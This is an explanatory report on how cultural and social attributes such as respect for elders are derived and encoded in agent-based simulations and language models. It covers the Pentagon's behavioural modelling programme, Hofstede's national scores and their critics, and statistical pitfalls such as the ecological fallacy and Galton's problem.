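# Encoding human, social and cultural attributes in AI models: how they are derived and why it is hard

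## What a cultural or behavioural attribute is and why modellers want it

Many computer models of human societies, and many AI systems that deal with people, depend on facts about what people value, how they treat one another and what they consider proper. An epidemic simulation needs a figure for how readily people obey a public-health order, and a chatbot that drafts a condolence letter needs information about what mourners in the recipient's country expect. Psychologists, anthropologists, economists, defence researchers and computer scientists have worked on obtaining such facts and putting them in a form a program can use. This work is hard, mostly because nobody can observe respect or trust directly, and because people who share a country or a village still differ.

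### Respect for elders in a simulated village

A modeller building a simulated farming village might set "respect for elders" to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number has no effect until the program uses it, commonly as a weight in a decision. For example, a young man can either earn a day's wages in town or stay for a council that the clan's elder has called. Deference gets a weight of 0.6 and income gets the remaining 0.4. Staying satisfies only deference and going satisfies only income, so he stays. He would also stay at 0.51, but at 0.49 he and every other young man with that setting would leave.

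How the number varies between people matters as much as its average. If ten young men all have 0.6, all ten attend the council. If five have 0.9 and five have 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but five go to town. A modeller who knows only the average for the village (or, more likely, for the country) can't tell these two cases apart.

Instead of a weight, 0.6 could be the chance that a villager obeys an elder on any one occasion, or the share of villagers who always obey. It could also stand for money. The economic model in *Cultural Transmission, Technology, and Treatment of the Elderly* (Baker and Jacobsen, 2024) calculates respect instead of taking it as an input. Parents cultivate in their children an interest in the culture, and the children, once older, compensate their elders in proportion to how far the parents cultivated it. Each of these readings calls for different evidence, so a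 survey about obedience would not help much with a model of money transfers.

*Rich Socio-Cognitive Agents for Immersive Training Environments* (Silverman, Pietrocola and colleagues, 2011) describes NonKin Village, a training game in which the player commands American forces and has to get along with about 50 simulated people from six families in a fictional Afghan village. Human role-players usually play the villagers in this kind of training, at some expense. The team used the same tools to make an Iraqi village of about 120 simulated people, modelled on one that the US Marine Corps had built in the California desert and staffed with Iraqi role-players. Every simulated villager has the same branching list of goals, standards and preferences, and the weights on the branches represent differences in personality and culture. The team generally got these weights by asking experts on the culture.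 The game also has a catalogue of social rules that a player can break, such as the rule against eating with the left hand, and each villager has a "grudge factor" that affects how fast an offence fades.

An expert's weight is at least a judgement by somebody who knows the place, but other numbers in a model have less support. The simulated village in *Modelling Contextualized Reasoning in Complex Societies* gets its kinship ties from a standard method for generating artificial networks. The method starts with regular ties between neighbours, then redirects each one, with a fixed probability, to somebody at random. The modellers set that probability at 0.2 and wrote "an assumption" beside it. Every simulation contains numbers like that, and labelling them is useful because readers then know which ones to doubt.

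### The terms

An attribute is a property of a person or group that a model uses as a variable, such as respect for elders, trust in strangers or willingness to obey an official. Many attributes stand for constructs, which nobody can observe directly and which modellers have to infer from what people say, write or do. Respect is a construct, and one observation that might point to it is a person standing up when a grandfather enters the room. An observable stand-in like this is called a proxy. Modellers also use proxies for whole cultures, as when an Afghan passport represents the values of a Helmand village. This is easy and very common, but it puts a Kabul software engineer and a village elder in the same category.

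Encoding an attribute means putting it into the model as a number, a rule, an instruction or a body of training data. A norm is a shared expectation about what people in a group should do in a given situation. Breaking a norm, unlike breaking a habit, brings disapproval, so Silverman and colleagues needed a catalogue of offences as well as a set of weights.

Culture can be defined as the values, norms, beliefs and habits that members of a group learn from one another and largely share, but van Lent, Core and colleagues (2008) warn in *Modeling of Culturally Affected Human Behavior* that the definition is "hotly debated". Modellers tend to list what they intend to simulate instead. Silverman and colleagues list four things: language and gesture; rules from outside the individual, such as laws, religious tenets and norms; the key beliefs of individuals and groups; and differences in how people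 process a situation, for example by building trust first or by going straight to the contract. They set out to model the last three. This approach is reasonable, but two teams who both report having "modelled culture" may have modelled quite different things.

This report discusses agent-based models and large language models (LLMs). An agent-based model simulates many individuals, called agents, who follow rules and react to one another. Their separate choices produce patterns in the whole group, such as a village. An LLM is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. ChatGPT and its rivals run on LLMs.

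### Attributes that someone enters and attributes that a model absorbs

In the village simulation, respect for elders is explicit, meaning that somebody entered it. It may be a parameter (0.6), a rule ("never contradict an elder in public") or a persona, which is an instruction to a language model to answer as a person with stated traits. An explicit attribute may be wrong, but a critic can find it, ask where it came from and change it. An experimenter can also raise it from 0.6 to 0.8, leave everything else alone, and see how attendance at the council changes.

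A language model acquires cultural attributes, such as deference to elders, during training, when a program repeatedly adjusts the model's very large set of internal numbers so that it predicts text better. The text includes sermons, novels, advice columns and complaints about in-laws, and predicting it well requires some grasp of who defers to whom. The finished model therefore has tendencies about elders that no one chose and no one can look up in a file. We call these attributes absorbed.

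The distinction between the two is not sharp. A modeller who tells a language model to answer as a 67-year-old Pashtun farmer has specified an age, an ethnicity and an occupation but nothing about respect, so whatever the "farmer" does about respect comes from the training text. Hand-built models also contain unexamined assumptions. Every NonKin villager has the same list of goals and standards, so a value missing from that list cannot influence any villager, whatever weights the experts supply.

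### The Defense Department's programme

The largest organised attempt on public record to fill in such blanks came from the US Department of Defense, which was interested in simulating people before it was interested in culture. *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) resulted from an 18-month review of the field by a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The panel was concerned with soldiers, vehicle crews and commanders on a simulated battlefield, and thought it enough for their visible behaviour to look right to the audience. Explanations of that behaviour might be useful in a review afterwards, but the simulation could run without them.

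In Iraq and Afghanistan, the people commanders most needed to understand were civilians, and this changed what the military wanted from modellers. By 2008, when the National Research Council published *Behavioral Modeling and Simulation*, the military services wanted models of individuals, groups and whole societies. In *Human Social Culture Behavior Modeling (HSCB) Program*, a set of slides arguing for a new programme, Biggerstaff quotes a general who had asked his brigade commanders what they would most have liked more of, and all of them said cultural knowledge.

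*Progress and Promise* (Boiney and Foster, 2013) recounts the findings of a Pentagon working group that reported in September 2006 on what the department already had. The group divided the field into 75 capabilities and rated how well existing investment covered each. Two rated green, 14 yellow and 59 red, and the reds included every capability to do with generating or managing data. The department lacked a core capability in the field, the data that models would need and the methods to collect it. A large majority of the projects dealt with modelling, visualisation and training, and very few with data or theory. Biggerstaff adds that developers had not designed the tools to work in new regions or with new tribal structures, so developers risked having to start again with each new deployment.

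The Human Social Culture Behavior Modeling Program followed in fiscal year 2008 and ran to 2013. It aimed to build up the applied science, develop computational models for understanding and forecasting behaviour, put those models into software that helps planners compare courses of action, and get the results into military use. It supported about 100 projects. One team surveyed religious attitudes and values in Egypt, Iraq, Lebanon, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Another interviewed more than 300 soldiers and marines who had served abroad and turned what they knew into a training course. A third extracted who did what to whom from over 30 million news stories to forecast crises. The department had planned to spend $198 million over the six years. Boiney and Foster expected the real figure to be $121 million, because annual funding levelled off at a little over $20 million instead of rising. Projects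 on data methods and tools made up 15 per cent of the total, which seems low given that the 2006 group had identified this area as one of the widest gaps.

Basic questions remained open while the programme ran. In July 2008, about 120 social scientists and military analysts met to list what the field needed, and Hartley (2008) sorted their answers into twelve categories in *Human, Social, Cultural Behavior (HSCB) Modeling Workshop I*. They wanted agreed definitions and guidance on which theory to use when several compete, as with the causes of terrorism. They also wanted data that would be kept up to date, with a record of its source and reliability. They preferred the word "forecasting" to "predicting" because the models might offer anything from a firm prediction to an exploration of what could happen.

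Two years later the National Research Council held a workshop on whether all this could rest on one shared framework. Captain Dylan Schmorrow, who ran the modelling programme, then in its third year, told the participants that he hoped to take back to his superiors some "clarification in the understanding of what data are needed". He also hoped for tools that would serve analysts, planners and field units alike, and thought the benefits would be huge. Several speakers doubted that such tools were possible. Robert Rubinstein of Syracuse University called the search for a general model of cooperation that works without reference to context a "fool's errand". David Kennedy, a criminologist, said his own field had looked for a unifying theory of crime without result. Close work with front-line people who knew the offenders was what had cut homicides in several American cities.

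The dispute is about whether an attribute such as deference means the same thing everywhere. If it does, the department could measure it everywhere, reuse the model and save a great deal of money. Otherwise, every village needs its own study, and the general model's output looks certain but doesn't describe any particular place.

For their 2013 review, Boiney and Foster asked 15 programme managers, Pentagon staff and military science advisers to rate progress since 2006 and the capability that existed by then, on a scale from 1 (very strong) to 5 (very weak). A few of the average scores bear directly on attributes:

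| Capability | Progress since 2006 | Capability at the time of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and ethnographic assessments of local needs | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Tools for collecting human intelligence and sociocultural data | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Understanding of individual and aggregate behaviour | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Ways to validate models of crowds, teams and organisations | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Collecting data in places closed to researchers | 3.6 | 3.9 |
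| Modelling how individual behaviour translates into group behaviour | 3.8 | 3.9 |

So collecting had improved more than understanding, and the step from individuals to groups, where the two villages with the same average differ, was among the weaker items. These are the opinions of 15 insiders, and the MITRE Corporation, which prepared the review, was also the programme's systems engineer. Such a group is likely to be generous, so the poor scores are easier to believe than the claims of progress.

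Boiney and Foster blame the remaining gaps mainly on the youth of the field and partly on a lack of money. They point out that six years of work on radar would have ended in 1940. They asked for roughly $50 million a year and for a centre whose work would include validating models and reusing them elsewhere. More money would surely have paid for more surveys, but it is much less clear whether it would have answered Rubinstein.

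### Why language models revived the question

The 2006 group complained that the data did not exist. The language model appears to make that complaint obsolete. It can produce a fluent answer within seconds when asked how a young man in a village in Helmand, Peru or Laos ought to greet his grandfather. The modeller with the blank setting can ask for a number, or she can drop the setting, give each villager a persona, and use the language model to determine who goes to the council.

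She loses the record that the 2008 workshop wanted attached to every piece of data. The model's answer comes with no sample, date or list of the people whose words it draws on. Elders who never write leave little text, and much of the training text about them may come from visitors, soldiers or grandchildren who moved away. A model can answer fluently even when it has little text to draw on, so fluency is a poor guide to how much evidence supports the answer. Defence planners are also no longer the only users. Anyone who asks a chatbot for advice about a family quarrel gets some view of what the young owe the old, whether or not anybody meant to supply one.

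An attribute needs the same work whether a modeller types it in or the model absorbs it from data. The modeller first has to decide which attribute to represent (public deference or material support, for example) and whose it is (this clan's or Pashtuns' generally). She then derives it from evidence, such as survey answers, written text or observed behaviour, and encodes it in the model. Next, she tests whether the simulated villagers do what real ones do in situations that were not used to set the attribute's value. Finally, she checks the model again before anyone uses it on a different population. This last step is easy to skip because software built for a village in Helmand will still run without error if the village is renamed as one in Iraq.

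## Choosing the attribute and the group it describes

Before she looks for evidence, the modeller of the farming village has to decide which attribute her question depends on and which group that attribute describes. She could choose a scale just because somebody has already published scores on it, and choose the country as her group just because the scores come by country. Many of this field's mistakes began with one of these two shortcuts.

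### Which attribute

The best-known ready-made scales come from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who used a survey of IBM employees to score whole countries on four cultural dimensions. Power distance is how far people with little power accept inequality as normal. Individualism is how far people act for themselves rather than as members of a group. Masculinity is how much people value assertiveness and competition over care and quality of life. Uncertainty avoidance is how nervous unclear situations make people.

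In *Pitfalls, Lessons Learned, and Future Needs*, a chapter of its 2008 report, a National Research Council committee warned against taking these dimensions "off the rack" as a general description of culture. A modeller needs a good theoretical reason to think that a dimension affects the behaviour she is modelling. The committee thought that cultural differences in drawing inferences might well be informative in a model of how an adversary reasons, but that masculinity would generally be irrelevant. Modellers also can't look up which attributes matter. In *Simulation Model Predicts Cultural Attitudes, Responses*, King (2012) wrote for the US Air Force that researchers had still not determined which cultural factors most affect performance.

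Power distance may not capture respect for elders, though the two seem similar. Hofstede was studying values at work, and a young man who never contradicts his foreman may still ignore a clan elder. It is better to start by writing down the decision that the model has to reproduce, which here is whether the young man stays for the council. His decision could depend on the wage in town, the elder's power to punish him, whether his brothers are staying, and how much he cares about the elder's good opinion.

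Deference is only one candidate on that list, and a trial run will show whether it is worth surveying. His choice flips when the weight on deference crosses 0.5. If everyone who knows the village puts that weight between 0.6 and 0.9, he stays at every value in the range, and a more exact figure would not change the forecast. If they put it between 0.4 and 0.6, the forecast depends on which side of 0.5 the weight falls, and the modeller should spend her money on measuring it.

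Modellers also choose attributes that fit the methods they are used to. The committee observed that people trained in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, often prefer to represent a culture as a mix of strategies for stylised games. That may suit a model of how an enemy organisation responds to an attack, but for a whole society it assumes that a conflict has two sides and that a culture settles into equilibrium, neither of which is usually true. The committee said this mismatch had led to misleading policy advice and left commanders surprised by shifts their models had omitted. Other modellers, especially those working outside their own field, add whatever variable anyone suggests. Each addition may help the model match existing cases, but that is poor evidence that it will match new ones.

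The 2008 report also lists treating culture as fixed among the errors modellers make. The committee noted that even modellers who want to guide an attempt to change a culture sometimes enter that culture as a constant. Suppose the village modeller wants to forecast what a new road will do over ten years. If deference stays at 0.6 throughout, the road can raise wages in the simulation but cannot change how the young regard the old, which may be the road's largest effect. The committee advised making such features adjustable wherever feasible.

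Some attributes do change over time. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture*, pooled 558 studies that measured values within Hofstede's framework. They found that power distance and uncertainty avoidance had been falling steadily worldwide, while individualism and masculinity were more stable. A power-distance score published in 1980 is therefore a doubtful input today, even if a modeller has good reason to use that dimension.

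### Whether culture comes apart into variables

All of this assumes that a modeller can separate deference from the rest of village life and express it as a number. Speakers disagreed about that at the workshop where Rubinstein made his "fool's errand" remark. The National Research Council's *Modeling Sociocultural Behavior* (2011) reports their session.

Mark Bevir of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that data about social life are data about webs of meaning. A belief gets its meaning from the other beliefs around it, so nobody can isolate one as a quantity with clear edges. In his summary for the National Research Council's *Abstracts of Background Papers* (2011), he called models and correlations "reifications", meaning abstractions that people mistake for things. He accepted numbers as additional data, which somebody still has to explain by telling a story, and he advised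 policymakers to gather every kind of data they could.

Jessica Glicken Turnley, a consultant who also worked at the Joint Special Operations University, made the more practical complaint that modellers replace narrative with "surrogates which strip it of context". They do so because researchers collect much of their material on culture as narrative, but programs require quantities. She also objected to the military phrase "human terrain" because culture, unlike physical terrain, can change when somebody arrives to study it. It exists in people's dealings with one another and with the researcher, so an analyst who thinks of it as a landscape is unlikely to ask what her own arrival has changed.

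Robert Sargent, an operations research specialist at Syracuse University, thought of data as unprocessed numbers, text, images and sound. An analyst structures them by counting, classifying and comparing, and he held that the resulting variables contain all the necessary qualitative information. On this view, processing need not lose anything and may reveal patterns that nobody could see in the raw material. Robert Albro of American University, who moderated the session, called the gap between the speakers an "epistemological divide".

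*Verbal Conceptual and Cultural Models*, another chapter of the National Research Council's 2008 report, uses the gift of a chicken to explain a theory by the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who holds that people in all cultures coordinate their dealings through a mix of four kinds of relationship. The expected response to the gift is gratitude among people who share freely, a show of deference between people of different rank, a later favour of similar worth between equals, and payment between traders. An odd return gift may cause only amusement, but paying for something meant as a gift is likely to give offence.

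Suppose a villager hands a chicken to a visiting officer, and a clerk codes the event as "gift, poultry, value $6". Turnley's objection holds for this record, because all four situations produce the same one and the officer can't tell from it whether to pay. Sargent can reply that if the clerk adds a column with four possible values, one for each kind of relationship, the officer can look up the response that will not offend.

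Some evidence suggests that such a column would work in many places. Fiske and his colleagues ran memory experiments with Bengali, Chinese, Korean, Vai (from Liberia and Sierra Leone) and American participants. They found that people group acquaintances in memory by their type of relationship with them. For many participants, the type of relationship accounted for more of the mistakes, such as recalling one person in place of another, than gender, race or age did.

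The clerk still has to interpret each gift before there are any data to process. That requires knowing who the giver is, what passed between the families last year, and whether the villagers regard the officer as a guest, a patron or a customer, which is the web that Bevir described. The giver may also mean two things at once, deference now and a claim on the officer's help later, and a column that holds one value per gift can't record both. Sargent is right that a variable can hold what a particular problem needs, but that variable already includes somebody's interpretation, as Bevir argued.

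How much the missing context matters depends on the use. Four values may be enough for a training game about avoiding offence, but they are nearly useless for explaining why two families fell out over a chicken. For that, the modeller needs the story. The 2008 committee likewise held that a model's purpose should determine its variables, and that modellers should validate it for a specific use and not "in general".

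Sargent and Turnley are closer on this point than their disagreement over data suggests. Sargent starts by stating the problem, builds a model of the causes, and only then works out what data the model requires. Turnley warns that a team that rushes to data is likely to ask for everything, or for the wrong things. She also thinks such a model might show a commander the range of futures that could follow an attack on a village, but she does not believe one would ever settle whether to attack the village or hand out soccer balls.

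In practice, Albro observed, modellers tend to use whatever is easiest to collect and load, such as news stories, national opinion polls and web pages. They could use officers' written assessments of Afghan districts only if the officers wrote them in standard categories, which would probably leave out anything nobody had expected. Some of this loss is unavoidable. *The Limits of Data*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that data stay stable across contexts only because people leave out some of their more sensitive ways of understanding the world. Modellers who know their purpose can at least decide what to leave out.

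### Whose attribute

The council model needs a figure for the deference of young men in one clan in one village. Almost certainly nobody has published one, so the modeller has to use a figure for a larger group they belong to, such as Afghans, Pashtuns, Pashto speakers, Muslims, farmers, or men under 25.

The 2008 committee thought that the national border might be a good group boundary for a fairly homogeneous country such as Japan. It suggested ethnic identities such as Kurd or Pashtun for Iraq or Afghanistan. Everyone belongs to several groups at once, which is a problem even when the boundary is well chosen. The committee pointed out that soldiers from two countries may behave more like each other in many respects than like civilians of their own nation and ethnic group.

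Researchers who study language models rarely discuss this choice. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, reviewed 90 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and found none that explicitly defined culture, although some used very broad phrases such as a group's "way of life". The omission is partly excusable because culture has so many definitions. A catalogue that two anthropologists compiled in 1952 contains 164 by Taras and colleagues' count and over 200 by the National Research Council's. Adilazuarda and colleagues argue that the researchers in effect defined culture by choosing a dataset. For example, researchers who test a model with questions about French food have chosen food to represent culture and the French as the group.

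Of the 90 papers Adilazuarda and colleagues surveyed, 37 used region as the proxy for culture, 35 used language and 17 used both. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 378 papers and recorded the main proxy in each. Language was the main proxy in 72.8 per cent, a country or other geographic region in 22.2 per cent, and something else in 5 per cent. Adilazuarda and colleagues looked only at work on large language models, while *CULTUREMINE* also included older methods and much work on translation, where language is the natural unit. The difference between the surveys is therefore not good evidence of a trend from region to language.

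Language has weaknesses as a proxy. English is spoken in Lagos, Delhi and Leeds, so a model that does well on English questions could be drawing on any of them, or more probably on the United States. Coverage is also very uneven. Among the language-based papers that covered at most ten groups, over half included English and about a third included Chinese, while only nine of the 113 languages appeared 20 or more times. Among the comparable papers based on geography, around half included the United States and India, and only nine of the 79 places appeared more than five times.

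Adilazuarda and colleagues note that researchers mostly take their categories from Western discussions of diversity and so tend to miss groupings such as caste, which may matter more than race in an Indian setting. Of the 55 papers in their review that chose a topic to stand for culture, 25 chose emotions and values, for which large surveys already have questions. The reviewers found no studies of kinship or pronouns.

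Both would tell a modeller a good deal about respect for elders. A Hindi speaker, for example, shows respect or intimacy by choosing among words for "you". Sitaram and colleagues (2023), cited by the reviewers, found that ChatGPT had learned a simplistic version of these conventions. The reviewers compare this version to what anthropologists call a thin description, an outsider's record of what people do without the reasons those people would give.

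### How much a country reveals about a person

Country is a good proxy for values if people within each country have similar values and people in different countries have different ones. Both conditions are plausible, because schools, laws and broadcasters mostly operate within one country, and travel was slow and expensive for most of history. But rulers drew many borders without regard to who lived there. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience.

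Taras and colleagues measured how far the two conditions hold by splitting the variance in values (the average squared distance from the overall mean) into variance between countries and variance within them. Depending on the dimension, 16 to 21 per cent lay between countries and the rest lay within them.

If differences between countries account for 20 per cent of the variance in deference, knowing a person's country reduces the typical error in predicting their deference by about 11 per cent. Suppose deference is measured on a scale with a standard deviation of 1 across everyone in the world. Guessing the world average for every person then gives a typical error of 1. Guessing the average for each person's country leaves only the error from differences within countries, which make up 0.80 of the variance, so the typical error falls to √0.80, or about 0.89.

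The same figure can be used to calculate the odds in a comparison of two people. The standard deviation of the country averages is √0.20, or about 0.45, which is also roughly the median gap between two countries picked at random. If one person is drawn from each of two countries that far apart, the difference between their scores has an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of √(0.80 + 0.80), or about 1.26. If scores are normally distributed, the person from the higher-scoring country scores higher about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Country is more informative at the extremes, and for two countries four times as far apart, the figure is 92 per cent.

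Estimates of the share vary, and the conclusion depends on which one is right:

| Share of variance between countries | Cut in typical error from knowing the country | Chance that the person from the higher-scoring country scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (Hofstede's own figure for his survey answers) | 2% | 56% |
| 10% (low end of an earlier pooled estimate) | 5% | 59% |
| 20% (near the top of Taras and colleagues' range) | 11% | 64% |
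| 30% (high end of the earlier estimate) | 16% | 68% |

The 20 per cent figure probably overstates how much of the variation among individuals lies between countries. Taras and colleagues used sample averages as their data points, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Gerhart and Fang, who reanalysed Hofstede's data in 2005, put the share between countries at 1 to 7 per cent of the variance in answers to the survey questions. That range may be too low, because answers to single questions contain a lot of random error, which counts as variation within countries.

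Other groupings sometimes did better than country. Occupation, with only seven categories, accounted for about half of the variance in power distance, and it also explained more of the variance in individualism than country did. Age and gender explained little on any dimension. Taras and colleagues also used a program to search for the best grouping for each dimension, and none had more than eight groups. The four groups for individualism followed wealth more than geography, with richer people more individualist than poorer people. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

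This is good evidence against using country by habit, but occupation isn't always the best choice. On masculinity, country accounted for 18.5 per cent of the variance and occupation for 12.8. Taras and colleagues still prefer occupation there, because its seven categories score better than country's 32 on a statistic that adjusts for the number of groups. A modeller who wants the most accurate guess and doesn't mind using 32 categories should prefer country. Several of the other alternatives, such as economic freedom and corruption, are facts about a country at a given time, so they cannot distinguish between neighbours in the same village. Taras and colleagues did not test language, religion or ethnicity, so they give no figure for the proxy that language-model researchers use most.

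### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is inferring a fact about individuals from a fact about group averages. The simplest case is to assign every member of a group the group's average, which in the village example predicts full attendance at the council. But if the young men's figures follow a bell curve centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, only 69 per cent will stay. Taras and colleagues found that researchers who compare countries often do not publish the spread needed for this calculation.

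A relationship between averages can also reverse among individuals. In the invented figures below, each country has three residents:

| Country | Years of schooling | Deference | Country averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 6, 8 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 6 years, 0.8 |
| B | 7, 9, 11 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 9 years, 0.6 |
| C | 10, 12, 14 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 12 years, 0.4 |

Across the country averages, three more years of schooling are associated with 0.2 less deference. Within every country, however, residents with more schooling defer more, perhaps because families that honour their elders also keep their children in school. A modeller who relied on the country averages would predict a deference of about 0.67 for the resident of country A with eight years of schooling, whose actual figure is 0.9. She would also predict that building schools makes young people less deferential, which these figures do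 not support.

Groups can also have properties that few of their members have. The 2008 committee gives the example of a rioting crowd that smashes windows and burns cars, though few of its members would do either alone. A modeller who gave each rioter a high score for violence would reproduce the riot but overestimate how violent the same people would be the next morning.

Hofstede insisted that his scores are suited to comparing nations, not individuals. Taras and colleagues complain that researchers responded mainly by replacing "culture" with "national culture" and adding a paragraph on limitations, and then used the scores as before. Taras and colleagues may risk the same mistake, since their remark about the two lawyers concerns individuals, while their data are sample averages.

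### Galton's problem

National averages are legitimate evidence for questions about nations, such as whether countries with more deferential populations spend more on pensions. But the modeller can easily overestimate how much evidence she has, because societies are not independent data points. Neighbouring societies copy from one another, and related societies inherit customs from a common ancestor. This is called Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who raised it in response to an early comparison of marriage customs.

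Suppose a researcher compares 20 societies and finds that herders respect their elders more than farmers do. The societies form four families of five, each descended from one ancestral people, and each family is either all herders or all farmers. Herding may encourage respect, or two of the ancestral peoples may have happened to be both herders and respectful, and their descendants kept both habits.

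A standard statistical formula shows how much such resemblance reduces the effective sample size. If *n* societies fall into families of size *m*, and respect has a correlation of *r* between members of the same family, the sample is equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent societies. For 20 societies in families of five, with *r* at 0.6, that is 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about six. Ordinary regression treats all 20 as independent, so it makes the margin of error look little more than half its true size, and a coincidence can be mistaken for a general pattern.

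People who test language models face the same difficulty. If a model answers well about Britain, Ireland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the results are closer to one success than to five. Adding more closely related countries makes the test look broader but adds little information.

Matthews (2019), in *Dealing with Culture as Inherited Information*, argues that new computational methods can now resolve the problem that related societies are not independent cases. Such methods generally take into account how closely the societies are related and, because relatives are likely to resemble one another, give less weight to each additional one. They can't create independent cases where few exist. Matthews adds that routinely including culture in models will require a good deal of data that researchers have rarely collected, including reliable data on religion and values.

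## Deriving attributes from surveys and interviews

Much of the data on values that modellers use comes from questionnaires. An interviewer in the farming village might ask each young man how strongly he agrees, from 1 to 5, that the young should obey their elders, and average the answers. It is much harder to know whether a 4 in this village expresses the same opinion as a 4 somewhere else than to calculate the average, and researchers still disagree about how much that matters.

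### From IBM's questionnaires to country scores

Hofstede derived his dimensions from staff surveys that IBM ran in two rounds between 1967 and 1973. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, he recalls having more than 100,000 questionnaires from subsidiaries in 40 countries. A psychologist by training, he first looked for patterns among individual employees. After "a long struggle", he found that the data made much more sense when he compared countries' average answers.

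His power distance score uses three questions. IBM asked employees how often people were afraid to disagree with their managers, from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom). It also described four kinds of manager and asked employees which kind their own boss was and which kind they would prefer. Two of the four make decisions alone, with or without explaining them, and another consults staff first. Hofstede then calculated for each country:

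power distance = 135 − 25 × (average answer about fear) + (% whose boss decides alone) − (% who prefer a boss who consults)

Suppose the fear question averages 3 in one country, 50 per cent of staff have a boss who decides alone, and 45 per cent would prefer one who consults. The score is 135 − (25 × 3) + 50 − 45, or 65. In a country where the three figures are 3.4, 40 and 60, the score is 30. Multiplying by 25 gives the fear question about as much influence as the percentages, and adding 135 puts most countries' scores between 0 and 100.

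All three questions are about bosses. Hofstede lists respect for elders as a correlate of power distance, but that correlation is between countries. The formula can't score an individual villager either, because answers that are positively correlated across countries may be negatively correlated among individuals. An employee who fears his boss may want a boss who consults employees for that reason, and the formula would then add points for his fear and subtract points for his wish.

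Hofstede's later work added two dimensions: long-term orientation (whether people direct their efforts towards the future or the present and past) and indulgence (how freely they satisfy the desire to enjoy life). Scores now exist for 76 to 93 countries, depending on the dimension.

### McSweeney's objections and Hofstede's reply

Brendan McSweeney published the best-known criticism of this method in *Human Relations* in 2002. He pointed out that some countries' samples were tiny, despite the large total. In Pakistan, for example, IBM surveyed 37 employees in the first round and 70 in the second. Hofstede had assumed that IBM's staff shared one company culture and that people in the same job shared one occupational culture, so any remaining differences between countries had to come from national culture. McSweeney saw no good evidence for these assumptions, and he doubted that one company's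 employees, answering questions about work, could represent a nation.

Hofstede (2002) replied in *Dimensions do not exist* that he was measuring differences between countries, which required matched samples, not samples of typical citizens. If IBM's staff are 20 points less deferential than their compatriots in every country, the survey still measures the gap between any two countries correctly. The argument fails if that difference varies between countries. People employed by an American computer company were probably a smaller elite in Pakistan than in West Germany. If the Pakistani staff were 30 points less deferential than other Pakistanis, and the German staff only 10 points less than other Germans, a survey of staff would understate by 20 points how much more deferential Pakistanis were than Germans.

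The case for the scores therefore depends on evidence from outside IBM, which Hofstede complained that McSweeney had not mentioned. While teaching at a business school in Lausanne in the early 1970s, Hofstede put some of IBM's questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries, and the main differences between countries reappeared. His 1980 book reported about 90 significant correlations between his scores and other data, such as income inequality and the share of wealthy countries' budgets spent on development aid, and the 2001 edition reported more than 400. By then, other researchers had also repeated the survey on groups such as airline pilots and consumers, in 15 to 32 countries at a time.

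Chance is a poor explanation for 400 significant correlations, because at the usual threshold one test in 20 comes out significant by chance, so it would take about 8,000 tests to produce that many. But the count leaves out the comparisons that failed, and some of the correlations may be due to national wealth, since individualism rises with it. Hofstede also concedes that replications usually confirm most but not all of the dimensions, and that which ones they confirm varies. The scores do seem to capture real and lasting differences between countries, but it is less certain that each score measures the attribute it is named after.

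McSweeney (2010), in *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis*, checked a case study that Hofstede had used in several publications as evidence that his scores can predict, and found that it had no predictive power. One bad example doesn't invalidate 400 correlations, but it is closer to what a modeller needs because she wants to forecast a particular case.

Hofstede's position was more modest than that of many people who use his scores. He used to write "CULTURE DOESN'T EXIST" for new students, meaning that culture, values and dimensions are constructs that researchers should drop once they stop helping to explain and predict behaviour. That seems the right test, and a modeller has to apply it separately to each behaviour she wants to simulate.

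### Ten questions and two axes

The World Values Survey avoids the problem of the single employer. Its researchers have interviewed samples of the general public, in successive waves, since the early 1980s. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to place countries on a map with two axes:

| Axis | Answers that put a country near the lower end |
|---|---|
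| Traditional to secular-rational | God is very important in my life; children should learn obedience and faith more than independence and determination; abortion is never justifiable; I am very proud of my nationality; more respect for authority would be good |
| Survival to self-expression | Economic and physical security matter more than having a say; I am not very happy; homosexuality is never justifiable; I have not signed a petition and never would; you have to be very careful about trusting people |

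To get from ten answers to two positions, the researchers first average the answers to each question by country and convert the averages to a common scale, on which 1 means one standard deviation above the average country. They then apply principal component analysis, which treats each country as a point in a space with ten dimensions, one for each question. Countries where God matters a great deal also tend to favour obedience in children and to oppose abortion, so the points form a long, flattened cloud. The analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, then the longest direction at right angles to the first. Each direction is a set of ten weights, and a country's position along it is the sum of its ten figures, each multiplied by the corresponding weight.

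According to the University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data*, the published indices also use varimax rotation, which turns the two axes together until each question counts heavily on one axis and little on the other. This keeps the countries' positions relative to one another but changes which questions each axis combines, and therefore what the researchers call each axis.

The two axes account for more than 70 per cent of the variance between countries in the ten answers, according to KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. They therefore summarise countries well, but they summarise individual people much less well. If a fifth of all the variation in answers lies between countries, the map captures about 14 per cent of the total. The University of the Philippines' *Researchers develop a method for creating maps that show how national cultures* describes a useful companion map for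 each country that plots individual respondents as points scattered around a mean.

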